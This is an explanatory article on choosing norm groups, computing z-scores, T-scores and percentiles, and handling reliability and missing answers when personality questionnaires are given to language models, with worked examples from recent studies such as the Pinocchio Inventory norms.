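# Norms and reference populations for scoring AI personality tests

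## Raw scores, norm groups and percentiles

A personality test turns a respondent's answers to a fixed list of statements into a score on one or more traits. Psychologists developed such tests for people, and researchers now give them to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In an invented example, a model scores 4.2 out of 5 on agreeableness. Human adults average 3.7 on the same test, so next to them the model looks unusually kind and accommodating. Other chatbots average 4.5 and rarely fall below 4.2, so next to them it looks unusually disagreeable. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so whether its score is unusual depends on the comparison group.

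Agreeableness belongs to the Big Five, one of the most widely used descriptions of human personality. The other four traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. Each is a continuum, with no line at which an introvert turns into an extravert. The five came out of statistical work on the words people use to describe one another, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg coined the name in 1981, according to IPIP's *Finding Scales to Measure Particular Personality Constructs*. (IPIP is the International Personality Item Pool, a free online collection of more than 3,000 questionnaire items.)

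Big Five questionnaires mostly rely on self-report, in which respondents rate statements about themselves and nobody checks the ratings against behaviour. One common version, the BFI-2, has 60 items, twelve for each trait, with answers from 1 to 5. Some items are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates less of the trait. The scorer flips those answers (a 2 becomes a 4), then averages the twelve to get the raw score for the trait. The *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a raw score as a sum or other combination of item scores.

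### From a raw score to a percentile

A norm group, or reference population, is the set of respondents who supply the comparison. Its norms are the published mean, spread or percentiles of their scores. The usual first step is to work out how far the new score, x, lies from the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely its members' scores scatter:

z = (x − mean) / SD

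Many test manuals then convert this z-score into a T-score, which gets rid of the minus signs and most of the decimals:

T = 50 + 10z

If the adults in the invented example have an SD of 0.6, the model's z-score is (4.2 − 3.7) / 0.6 = 0.83, and its T-score is 50 + 8.3, or about 58. Its percentile is the percentage of the group that scores lower. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a z-score of 0.83 falls at about the 80th percentile.

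| Norm group (invented numbers) | Mean | SD | z for a raw score of 4.2 | T | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 3.7 | 0.6 | +0.83 | 58 | 80th |
| Human adults who differ less from one another | 3.7 | 0.25 | +2.0 | 70 | 98th |
| Other chatbots | 4.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 | 35 | 7th |

The two adult groups have the same mean but different spreads. The less a group's scores vary, the more unusual it is to score half a point above its mean. Percentiles read off the normal curve can also mislead. In a group with a mean of 4.5 and an SD of 0.4, nobody can get a z-score above 1.25, because the scale stops at 5. For a group like that, it is safer to work out the percentile by counting how many members score lower.

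The same reversal occurs with real models. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 models and published provisional norms for two kinds: base models, which have learned only to predict text, and post-trained models, such as chatbots, which have been trained further to behave as assistants. One scale, labelled B, runs from 0 to 1 and covers warmth, absorption, a sense of meaning and similar pleasant things that a model may claim about itself. A score of .56 on B is at the 10th percentile among post-trained models but above the 75th among base models. Scores also vary more among base models, whose middle 80 percent run from .28 to .58, compared with .56 to .75 for post-trained models.

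None of this determines how far from the mean a score must be to count as "high". IPIP suggests treating scores within half an SD of the mean as average. On a normal curve, about 38 percent of people are then average, 31 percent low and 31 percent high. By that rule, the invented model is high on agreeableness compared with adults and low compared with chatbots. But the rule also puts most of the norm group outside the average band, so a "high" score can be far from unusual.

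### Fixed standards and the midpoint

All the readings above are norm-referenced, meaning they place a score among other respondents' scores. A criterion-referenced reading compares the score with a fixed standard, regardless of how others score, as a driving test does. Reviewers who follow the *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025), from the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA), look for one of two kinds of support for such a standard. Either trained judges agreed on the cut-off (fewer than five judges is typically too few), or data link the cut-off to an outcome outside the test.

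The two readings can disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer will tolerate an assistant dropping a correct answer under user pressure in at most 2 trials out of 100. Rival models do so in 10 and the new model in 8, so the new model is less deferential than its peers but still fails the standard. The developer needs the standard to see this failure and the norm data to see that the rest of the market has the same problem.

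A reader who sees 3.4 out of 5 and thinks "fairly agreeable" has compared the score with 3, usually without noticing. That 3 is the midpoint of the answer scale and doesn't describe any population. If "I am kind" is changed to "I am always kind to everyone", most people's ratings will drop, but the midpoint will stay the same. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can fill in the BFI-2 as particular people would. It includes a constant guess of 3 as an explicit baseline, alongside norms from an internet sample of over 130,000 people. The people in that sample averaged slightly above the midpoint, with SDs mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The gap was much larger for openness among the 125 Facebook users in the main experiment. Their median score was 4.25 with an SD of 0.62, so a respondent who scored a "neutral" 3 would be about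 two SDs below the typical user.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A person answering a questionnaire remembers the earlier answers, but with a model the tester decides what it sees. Plisiecki and colleagues put each item in a fresh conversation, so that no answer could influence the next, and asked for a single number. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to 1.0, so the same question could get a different answer each time. Di Cursi and colleagues tried both one item per prompt and the whole questionnaire in one prompt, at temperature 0, and ran their main experiments five times. The results were nearly identical, but a model at temperature 0 mostly repeats itself by design, so the repeats reveal little about how strongly it favours an answer.

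Models also sometimes refuse to answer, for example by replying that they have no feelings to rate. Plisiecki and colleagues counted such replies as missing and scored a model only if it gave at least 18 valid answers out of 24 on each scale. Twenty-three models, all post-trained, missed this threshold, some because they refused too often and some small ones because they could not keep to the answer format. The resulting norms therefore under-represent the models that most resist questions about themselves, which is a weakness in norms for self-description.

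Base models need different handling because they don't hold conversations. In a pilot, a chat format got usable answers from a base model about 5 percent of the time. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore restricted the base models' output to the numbers on the scale, which produced valid answers every time but made refusal impossible. They acknowledge that any contrast between base and post-trained models then mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. This also applies to the two percentiles for a B score of .56.

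### How much of a score is noise

Few respondents get exactly the same score twice. Reliability is the degree to which scores stay consistent over repeated testing, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (none). It converts into the standard error of measurement (SEM), the scatter to expect in one respondent's scores over many sittings:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

T-scores have a standard deviation of 10 in the norm group, so a reliability of .84 gives a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 10 × √0.16 = 4 points. Roughly 95 percent of observed scores fall within two SEMs of the respondent's long-run average. With that reliability, the invented model's T-score of 58 against adults has a margin of 50 to 66, which includes the adult average of 50. Its T-score of 35 against other chatbots has a margin of 27 to 43, which is entirely below the chatbot average of 50. These figures support the claim that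 the model is less agreeable than other chatbots, but not the claim that it is more agreeable than people.

The reliability has to come from the same kind of respondent as the one being scored. A figure from human data describes how consistently people answer, and a model may be more or less consistent. Plisiecki and colleagues had data from an earlier study that happened to give the same items twice to the same 50 models, and the two sets of answers correlated at only about .53. Scales have many items because single items are this noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k items that each have reliability r as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so twelve items with a reliability of .53 each reach .93 together.

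Reliability also varies between kinds of model. On the questionnaire's other scale, A, which covers distress, flaws and other awkward admissions, internal consistency was .87 among post-trained models but only .62 among base models. These values give SEMs of 3.6 and 6.2 T-score points, respectively, so a gap from the mean that exceeds measurement error among post-trained models may fall within it among base models.

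### Choosing a norm group, and replacing it

Makers of human tests first define the population they want to describe, then try to draw a sample, ideally at random, that matches it on age, gender, education and anything else that might affect scores. EFPA considers a sample of fewer than 200 people too small for most purposes. With 200 people, the standard error of the mean is 0.071 SD, or about 0.7 of a T-score point, and estimates are much less certain in the tails, where most scores called "unusual" fall. The model norms from Plisiecki and colleagues are based on 82 base and 101 post-trained models, so it is accurate to call them "provisional".

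A large sample does not make up for a badly chosen norm group. The internet sample of 130,000 consisted of people who chose to take a test on a website. NCME uses the separate term "user norms" for statistics from self-selected test takers who do not represent a well-defined population. Narrower groups can be more informative. Twomey and Johnson (2022), in *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland*, built free tables from 18,591 people and split them by age, so a teenager's score need not be compared with a fifty-year-old's.

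EFPA also expects norm data to be collected with the same items, instructions and conditions as the scores being compared with them. Switching a personality questionnaire from paper to screen seems to matter little for people, but a model's scores may not be comparable with the norms if it answers sixty items in one prompt and the norm group answered them one at a time.

Norms can go out of date as populations change. EFPA rates them as excellent up to ten years and inadequate from twenty. In *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)*, Uttl, Sikma and Tat (2025) gave a clinical questionnaire to 204 Canadian students and scored it on American adult norms from 1990. About 95 percent of the students had an "elevated" T-score, meaning 60 or more, on at least one of 22 scales. This is weaker evidence of outdated norms than it looks, because if the scales were unrelated, about 98 percent of the original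 norm group would have scored that high on at least one by chance. The real scales overlap, which would lower that number. The averages are better evidence. The students' mean T-score for anxiety was 67, where an up-to-date norm group would average 50. Nationality and age group may explain part of the gap, but Uttl and colleagues also cite American student samples whose scores have drifted by about one SD since 1990.

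Turnover is faster with models. When Plisiecki and colleagues returned to the earlier study's 50 models after eight months, nine were no longer available.

Some psychologists prefer not to use published norms at all. The IPIP site offers none, and IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* tells readers to be "very wary of using canned 'norms'" because one may never find a population that one's sample represents. It adds that "most 'norms' are misleading" and that people should not use them. The page is unsigned, but Goldberg wrote most of the site's items and oversaw it until his death in March 2026, according to IPIP's *International Personality Item Pool* (1998). The site recommends local norms instead. For example, it suggests that a teacher who wants to give students feedback compare each student's score with the mean and SD of their class.

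EFPA in principle rates a test without norms or cut-offs as insufficient. Local norms, which compare each model with the rest of its batch, have one large advantage for models, since a tester can give every model in the batch identical prompts on the same day. However, they can't show whether the batch as a whole is unusual. If every chatbot in it has become more flattering than last year's, the group will still look ordinary when compared with its own average.

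### Four possible baselines

Human adults have the best-documented norms and are the group most readers have in mind, but comparing a model with them requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to its trait in the same way in people and in models. Comparing a model with other models shows whether it stands out among the systems a user might choose instead, provided the differences reflect more than response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement. A tester can also create simulated respondents by asking a model to answer as one described person after another, which provides a human-like norm group that has taken exactly the same test as the model. Comparing a model with its own earlier versions shows whether it has changed, but not how it ranks against others.

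## The case for human adult norms

People who use an assistant usually have a human comparison in mind. A school choosing between a chatbot and a human tutor wants to know which will be more patient with its pupils. A manager who hands customer complaints to a model wants to know how its manner differs from that of the staff who used to answer them. Neither would learn much from a score that only compares the model with other chatbots.

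Human norms can also draw on large samples, and some are free. OpenPsychometrics' *IPIP-FFM Dataset* (2018) contains more than a million people's answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The file includes individual answers, not just averages, so a tester can rescore them or keep only those from one country. By comparison, the model norms from Plisiecki and colleagues come from 183 models.

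Human norms also make it possible to compare studies that tested different models, which matters when models go out of service within months. In *Mind the (AI) Gap* (2024), Hamalwa gave a 220-item clinical questionnaire to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that GPT-3.5 scored as more anxious than the general population. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues found that nine newer models generally scored as more emotionally stable than people. The studies used different questionnaires and human samples, so the numerical difference between their scores is not meaningful. But both compare models with a human mean, which shows that the results go in opposite directions.

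Without human norms, testers tend to fall back on the midpoint of the answer scale. Shao and colleagues gave models seven questionnaires but compared them with people on only one. They described the models' shared profile on all seven by its distance from the midpoint. The score for sadistic impulse was among the furthest below the midpoint, but most people presumably score low on it too, so the low score isn't evidence that the models are unusually gentle.

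### Nine models and 603,322 people

Shao and colleagues tested two Claude models, two GPT-5.4 models, two Gemini 2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. The seven questionnaires covered the Big Five, moral values, thinking style, utilitarian judgement, readiness to excuse harmful conduct, preference for hierarchy between social groups, and sadistic impulse. Each model took all seven five times in Chinese and five times in English, for a total of 90 sittings and 14,130 planned questions. The researchers put each item in a fresh conversation. In the prompt, they told the model to answer from its "usual stable tendencies", not to play a human, and to reply N/A if a statement had no stable equivalent for an AI.

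For their human sample, Shao and colleagues cut the OpenPsychometrics file from 1,015,341 records to 603,322. They kept a record only if it was the only one from its internet address and had a valid answer to all 50 items. The first rule removes many people who took the test twice, but also families and students who shared a connection. They set no minimum response time, so people who clicked at random stayed in. Random clicking averages about 3, which pulls the human mean towards the midpoint and makes a high-scoring model look slightly more unusual. The effect is probably small. If 5 percent of people clicked at random on a trait where everyone else averaged 3.8, the mean would drop by 0.04.

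They then calculated a z-score for each model on each trait, using the mean and SD of these 603,322 people. Each model's score was its mean over all ten sittings, five in each language. The paper charts the z-scores and reports that models and people overlapped most on extraversion. On the other four traits, the models generally scored higher and clustered more tightly.

| Trait | Models compared with people | Items that models left unanswered |
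|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Most overlap | 24.9% |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | Higher, one of the two largest gaps | 27.4% |
| Conscientiousness | Higher, one of the two largest gaps | 22.0% |
| Agreeableness | Higher | About 7% on average for agreeableness and intellect together |
| Intellect or imagination (openness) | Higher | See agreeableness |

One would expect this tight clustering from products that companies train towards similar goals, and Shao and colleagues attribute it to training and deployment rather than to human-like traits. It also reflects the samples, since the human spread comes from 603,322 people and the models' spread comes from nine models, including three pairs that each come from a single company.

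### Averaged runs and missing answers

Each person in the human file took the test once, while a model's score is the mean of ten runs. The model's score is therefore less noisy than the individual human scores used as norms.

Comparing a model's average over ten runs with the scores of people who took the test once makes the model look slightly less unusual than a fairer comparison would. Suppose the human test has a reliability of .85. If people had also taken it ten times and their scores had been averaged, their SD would shrink by about 7 percent, and a model's z-score of 1.0 would rise to 1.08. With a reliability of only .60, it would rise to 1.25. Averaging the model's runs therefore can't explain why the models look unusual.

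The average doesn't show how much a model varies from one conversation to the next. A model that scores 3.5 in half its runs and 4.5 in the other half has a mean of 4.0, although no run scores 4.0. Compared against human norms, it would look the same as a model that scored 4.0 every time.

The evidence on this variation is mixed, though the findings may not conflict. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied significantly more than people's over repeated tests, and that models were very sensitive to changes in item wording. Shao and colleagues report high repeatability for most of their newer models, with Kimi-K2 the least consistent. Their item-level figures measure whether a model rates the same items high and the same items low each time. A model that always agrees with flattering statements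 and rejects unflattering ones will do well on that measure even if its trait scores drift. Retest reliability in people, by contrast, normally means that the people who scored highest the first time also score highest the second time.

Averaging over languages causes a separate problem, because the OpenPsychometrics file is in English. Switching from English to Chinese tended to lower the models' scores on agreeableness, emotional stability and intellect, and to raise their scores on extraversion. An English-only comparison would probably show larger gaps on the first three traits.

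The missing answers are harder to deal with. Models left 17.8 percent of the Big Five items unanswered, and Shao and colleagues scored each trait from the items they did answer, while every person in the human sample had answered all 50. Suppose a model averages 4.4 on seven of a trait's ten items and skips three that it would have answered with a 3. Its score would be 3.98 if it had answered all ten, so with a human SD of 0.7, skipping the three items raises its z-score by 0.6.

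Nobody knows what the models would have answered, so the real error could be larger or smaller and could go in either direction. In the table, the two traits with the largest gaps between models and people are also among the three with the most missing answers, which is some reason for concern. But extraversion had nearly as many missing answers as emotional stability and overlapped most with people, so missing answers don't produce a gap by themselves.

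The 17.8 percent also understates how often models declined to answer. The prompt allowed N/A, but when a model used it, the software repeated the item, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first numerical answer. A model that replied N/A to an item 60 percent of the time would leave it unanswered only about 8 percent of the time. After these retries, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left 1.9 percent of items unanswered across all seven questionnaires and DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.8 percent, so two models' scores on the same trait can come from different sets of items. Models also skipped more items in English (17.2 percent) than in Chinese (9.5 percent), so a tester who uses only English to match the human sample gets more missing data.

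When a model skips items, a tester can drop those items from all 603,322 records in the public human file and recalculate the human mean and SD from the items the model answered. The model's score and the human norms would then cover the same statements, but this is only a partial fix. It would still be unclear how to treat a model that skips the items on which it would have looked worst.

### Which humans?

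In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) criticize researchers for comparing models with "humans" as if people were psychologically much the same everywhere. Testers have used quite different groups of people as norms.

| Human sample | Size | Who took part | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPsychometrics, after cleaning | 603,322 | Visitors to a test website, 2016–2018, in English | 50-item Big Five |
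| Srivastava and colleagues | 132,515 | Adults aged 21–60, mostly from the United States, late 1990s to early 2000s | 44-item Big Five |
| College students | 399 | Students | 40-item thinking-style test |

Even the smallest of these samples is big enough to estimate a mean, so who took part matters more than how many did. If people who seek out personality tests are 0.3 SD more open than adults in general, even a sample of a million of them will overestimate the adult mean by about 0.3 SD.

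College students supplied the norms for the Rational-Experiential Inventory, which measures how much people say they rely on analysis and on intuition. In an informal test of five models, OpenAI's o3 chose the neutral 3 for all 40 items. This placed it near the 20th percentile on both analysis and intuition, because the students rated themselves above 3 on average. College students may well enjoy analysis more than other adults do. If so, the same answers would rank higher on analysis in the general population.

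The 132,515 adults described in *Development of Personality in Early and Middle Adulthood* (Srivastava, John and colleagues, 2003) belong to the self-selected internet sample that Di Cursi and colleagues used as their reference. Scientific American reported at the time that participants received automatic feedback on their personality in return. These norms are now more than twenty years old, which the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations would rate as inadequate. They also come from the 44-item Big Five Inventory, whereas Di Cursi and colleagues gave their models the revised 60-item version. They are harder to rescore than the OpenPsychometrics file because researchers must apply for the raw data under the access policies of the Gosling–Potter Internet Personality Project (2025), which runs the site where the data were collected.

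The OpenPsychometrics file is the better choice for most purposes. Even IPIP, which generally distrusts published norms, prefers it to an older file of 19,719 cases from the same source. It is unclear whether high scores on the older file's fourth scale indicate neuroticism or emotional stability, and a tester who guessed wrong would report calm models as anxious.

The age of the norm group also matters. Srivastava and colleagues found that conscientiousness and agreeableness rise through adulthood, so a model that looks very conscientious next to 21-year-olds will look less so next to 60-year-olds. IPIP suggests comparing a person with others, usually of the same sex and in a particular age range, but a model has neither a sex nor an age. The tester has to choose the age group on another basis, such as the age of the tutors or clerks whose work the model will do. Norm tables split by age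 help only partly, since those from Twomey and Johnson put everyone aged 30 and over in one group.

### Models and national populations

Average trait levels also differ between countries. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025) cites surveys that found lower extraversion in East Asia and higher conscientiousness in Western Europe. A model with a given extraversion score will therefore look more outgoing against East Asian norms than against the norms of a more extraverted country.

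Models resemble some national populations more than others, although the evidence comes from surveys of values rather than personality tests. Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Unlike the internet samples above, these samples were representative of each nation's adults. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with the necessary data, those culturally more distant from the United States tended to resemble GPT less (r = −.70). However, GPT was an outlier on some dimensions, so it may not closely resemble even Americans.

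That was an early model, but later work has reached similar conclusions. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compares five models and finds that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closest to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, and that BLOOM, an open multilingual model, is the least close. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) covers five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated that work with 88 countries and twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They used ten survey questions to place each country and model on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression and one from traditional to secular values. Ten of the models gave enough answers to be placed, and all ten, including four from China, fell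 in the self-expression half.

The position of any single model is much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the tone of the instructions between neutral, friendly and combative, and one model moved by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. In 42 percent of the cases they could calculate, a model varied more across repeated runs and rewordings than the models varied from one another. That makes it hard to rank the models, but it doesn't undo the finding that they lean the same way as a group.

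Another reason for caution is that the instructions began by telling the model it was a human being, often an "average" or "typical" one. The answers may therefore reflect the model's picture of a typical person, which could be Western even if the model would not describe itself in a Western way.

For personality norms, this mostly affects how far a result generalises. People who take English-language tests online are probably among those whose values the models match best. The nine models in the study by Shao and colleagues still differed from these test-takers on four of five traits, so the difference is unlikely to come only from comparing Western-leaning models with people from elsewhere. The gap could be wider or narrower in Ethiopia, because similar values don't necessarily mean similar personality scores.

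### Describing answers without claiming a trait

Critics of human norms object that a high score may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person. Shao and colleagues accept this point. They call their comparisons "descriptive distributional benchmarks" and state that they do not assume measurement invariance. A statement such as "this model's answers scored higher than those of 90 percent of the sample" can be true whatever caused the answers, even if the model has no personality.

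This also answers part of IPIP's objection that respondents may not represent the norm population. A model represents no human population, but a school comparing it with human tutors needs only a well-described norm group that resembles those tutors.

Hamalwa went well beyond description, treating each model as a "patient" and matching GPT-4's scores for anxiousness, hostility and impulsivity to tendencies towards borderline and paranoid personality disorders. A psychiatric diagnosis depends on how someone feels and behaves over years, which GPT-4's answers to a questionnaire can't establish. The norms were not at fault, because the same scores would have supported the claim that GPT-4 endorsed more anxious statements than most people in the norm group.

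The modest reading loses some of the original appeal of human norms. The school wanted to know whether the assistant would be more patient than a tutor, and a description of its questionnaire answers doesn't settle that, though it can suggest what to test. If a model's conscientiousness score is higher than almost anyone's, the natural next step is to give the model and some people the same long, tedious task and count how many finish it properly.

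## The case for norms drawn from other models

A company that has already decided to buy a chatbot needs to compare chatbots with each other rather than with people. Human percentiles for a trait like conscientiousness would hardly help it choose, because the models that Shao and colleagues tested clustered above the human average.

The same goes for an auditor who finds that a new assistant describes itself as extremely warm. If every other assistant does too, the cause is probably something that developers have in common, so there is little reason to question this company in particular. Under the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, as quoted in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, norms should include the groups "with whom test users will ordinarily wish to compare their own examinees", which for buyers and auditors are other models.

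Comparing models also shows which traits are worth comparing. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, told nine models to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had another model judge from the reply which trait had been chosen. They ran 10,256 rounds per model and ranked 144 traits by how often each model favoured them. The nine rankings were similar, with an average correlation of .76. "Structured" ranked first for six models, and "sycophantic" was in the bottom 15 for all nine. The rankings differed most for traits in the middle of the list, such as "poetic" and "playful", so those are the traits on which a buyer has a real choice. But each ranking compares traits within a single model, so two models can both rank "structured" first and still differ in how structured their replies are.

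A buyer choosing among five candidate models may not need norms. EFPA accepts raw scores alone when a test's only purpose is to rank applicants and pick the best. Norms become useful when the buyer has tested only one model, or wants to know whether the gap between two candidates is large compared with the differences among models on the market.

### A test built from models' answers

Some tests have no human norms. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asks about habits such as adding disclaimers nobody requested, which no human questionnaire covers. The 48-item Pinocchio Inventory, by Plisiecki and colleagues, is a less obvious case because people could answer most of its items.

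The inventory grew out of an earlier study, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), in which 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires on topics ranging from personality to mindfulness. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in their scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed feelings, bodily sensations and an inner life, and partly how far it gave socially desirable answers. A reanalysis split this dimension in two, and the inventory has a 24-item scale for each part.

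| Scale | What its items cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Feeling overwhelmed, losing control, physical tension, self-criticism, flaws, socially risky claims | "I tend to be lazy"; "Gaining power is one of my ambitions" |
| B | Pleasure, warmth towards others, absorption in stories, inner speech, meaning, being oneself | "Even little things can make me happy"; "I'd call myself soft-hearted" |

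Four items on each scale are reverse-keyed. A model's score is the mean of its 24 answers, rescaled so that 0 is full disagreement and 1 is full agreement.

Plisiecki and colleagues put tension, laziness and a desire for power on one scale, scale A, which psychologists would not normally do, because models that report one of these traits tend to report the others. They attribute this to companies training assistants not to describe themselves this way, with more success in some models than in others. A researcher could give scale A to a thousand people and publish the average, but that number would probably combine several unrelated traits. Because the scale describes how models differ, other models are its natural norm group.

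Plisiecki and colleagues prepared three versions of every item: the original from a human questionnaire, a paraphrase, and a new statement about the same theme. In July 2026 they gave all three to the 41 served models (those users reach through a company's servers) that were still available from the earlier study. Scores on the same scale correlated at .84 across versions, even though the versions shared no sentences, while scores on different scales correlated at only .27. This is good evidence that the scales measure something broader than a reaction to particular wording.

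For the final test, they kept the best-performing version of each item, which gave 29 paraphrases, 12 originals and 7 new statements. A version can come out best of three by chance, so they repeated the selection 100 times using about half the models and checked the result on the other half. Average reliability in the models not used for selection was .92 for A and .90 for B.

They then gave the final test to 206 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from 11 organisations and included 82 base models and 124 post-trained ones. Of the base models, 67 were matched to their own post-trained versions. Each model answered once as itself and once as a typical person. The provisional norms use the answers models gave as themselves and leave out the 23 post-trained models with too few valid answers.

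### Reading the norms table

The table lists the scores at five percentiles.

| Scale | Norm group | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | .27 | .37 | .43 | .52 | .58 |
| A | Post-trained | .34 | .41 | .48 | .54 | .59 |
| B | Base | .28 | .39 | .47 | .53 | .58 |
| B | Post-trained | .56 | .61 | .66 | .72 | .75 |

On B, the score of .56 that marks the 10th percentile of post-trained models falls between the 75th percentile (.53) and the 90th (.58) of base models. Linear interpolation assumes that scores are spread evenly between those two points:

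75 + (.56 − .53) / (.58 − .53) × 15 = 84

So the same score is at about the 84th percentile of base models. Because the table gives only two decimals, rounding alone could move this percentile by two or three points.

On A, a score of .34 is also at the 10th percentile of post-trained models. Among base models, it falls between the 10th percentile (.27) and the 25th (.37), and the same method gives 10 + (.34 − .27) / (.37 − .27) × 15 = 20.5, or about the 20th percentile. The choice of group therefore matters far more for B than for A. The median post-trained model scores .66 on B, which is above the 90th percentile of base models, whereas the two groups' medians on A are only .05 apart.

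The post-trained row is the appropriate one for a chatbot. The base row is mainly for researchers who want to know whether a model still describes itself as a base model would. Plisiecki and colleagues tested measurement invariance between the two groups and rejected it, mostly because of A, so the base row is less trustworthy for that trait.

The table also helps a buyer judge a difference between two candidates. The quarter of post-trained models just above the median all score between .66 and .72 on B, so in that range even a gap of .05 on the 0-to-1 scale corresponds to about 21 percentile points. In a group this small and tightly packed, that gap could also be noise.

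### Claude Opus 4.7 in two groups of models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored .25 on A and .68 on B. It is one of the 41 served models, so its scores can be compared with those of the other served models and with the open-weight norms.

| Scale | Opus 4.7 | Among 101 open-weight post-trained models | Among 41 served models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .25 | Below the 10th percentile (.34) | Eighth lowest (median .40) |
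| B | .68 | Just above the median (.66) | Just below the median (.69) |

On A, Opus 4.7 looks very unusual among the open-weight models, more than 90 percent of which score higher for self-reported distress and flaws. Its score is also low among the 41 served models, but seven of them score lower, and four of those, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro, score only .09. Fifteen of the served models are below the open-weight group's 10th percentile, so a buyer who used the open-weight norms would conclude that more than a third of the leading commercial models were unusual.

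On B, the verdict changes from slightly above average to slightly below, but the difference is too small to mean much.

The served models' scores are averages over all three versions of the test, while the open-weight norms come from the final version. EFPA treats norms from a different version of a test as inadequate unless there is evidence that the versions are equivalent. A few models have both kinds of score, which provides some evidence. For six of them, including Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3 Super, the two scores differ by at most .04 on A and .09 on B. Opus 4.7's A score is .09 below the 10th percentile, so it would probably still place low on the final version. Its B score is only .02 above the open-weight median, a difference that could easily disappear on that version.

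None of this makes Opus 4.7 better or worse than its rivals. The project's score browser, *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, is labelled "A measurement, not a leaderboard", and a high score is no better or worse than a low one on either scale. A low A score could mean that a model has nothing to report, or that its developer trained it not to report what it has.

### What counts as one respondent?

The example shows how much a model's score depends on which models are in the norm group. A norming report should specify the population, the sampling procedure, the participation rate, any weighting and the dates of testing, according to the *Standards*. With people, at least the first step is clear, because each person is one respondent.

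A tester can collect as many completed questionnaires from models as the budget allows. If Plisiecki and colleagues had run the test 30 times on each of the 101 post-trained models, they would have 3,030 sets of answers, three times what EFPA asks for in an excellent norm sample, but the sample would still cover only 101 models. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated answers from one model share the same parameters and training history, and treating them as separate participants makes results look more precise than they are. Contreras ran every item 30 times but weighted the runs so that each model counted once.

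What counts as one model is less clear. A developer may offer the same model with and without extended reasoning, and a bank and a games company may give it very different instructions. It makes sense for a buyer to test the product as its users will meet it, including those settings. A researcher studying training would rather test the model without the instructions. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises testers to define the unit of analysis before they start and to state which versions and dates their conclusions cover.

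Eleven of the 101 post-trained models in the open-weight norms are unfinished versions of OLMo that few buyers would recognise. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo family, publishes its models at several stages of training. OLMo 2 13B counts three times, twice as an intermediate version and once as the finished model, with almost identical A scores of .48, .47 and .48. The unfinished versions are valuable for studying how training changes self-description, but norms for products on sale should leave them out.

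### Weighting models by use

A norm group can weight all models equally or weight each model by how much people use it. Suppose there are ten assistants. One handles 55 percent of all conversations and scores 4.0 on agreeableness, and the other nine score between 4.3 and 4.7. With equal weights, a new model that scores 4.2 is at the 10th percentile, because it scores higher than only one of the ten assistants. Weighted by use, it is at the 55th percentile, because that one assistant handles 55 percent of conversations.

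Both figures are correct. A buyer can pick any of the ten products regardless of their popularity, so the unweighted figure suits them. The weighted figure is better for a regulator or a social scientist who wants to know whether the new model would change what the public is used to.

In human testing, EFPA advises against weighting any respondent from an under-represented group above 2. The popular assistant in the example would need a weight of 5.5, because it makes up a tenth of the sample and over half of the conversations. Such a large weight is less worrying here because the popular assistant represents only itself. In human testing, a handful of respondents would have to stand in for thousands of people whom nobody tested. The practical obstacle is that companies seldom publish how many conversations each model handles, and the shares can change as soon as an app switches its default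 model. A tester without reliable figures should publish unweighted norms and label them as unweighted.

### Models from the same developer

Of the 101 post-trained models, 18 belong to OLMo and 18 to PLLuM, a family of Polish models. Together they make up more than a third of the norm group, which includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Fifteen of the PLLuM models score above the group's median of .48 on A, and none scores below .42. They therefore raise the score needed to reach a given percentile, which makes other models look lower on A than they otherwise would.

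Related models also provide less information than unrelated ones. Survey researchers handle the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They use the design effect, the factor by which such clustering reduces the effective size of a sample. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, defines it as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)
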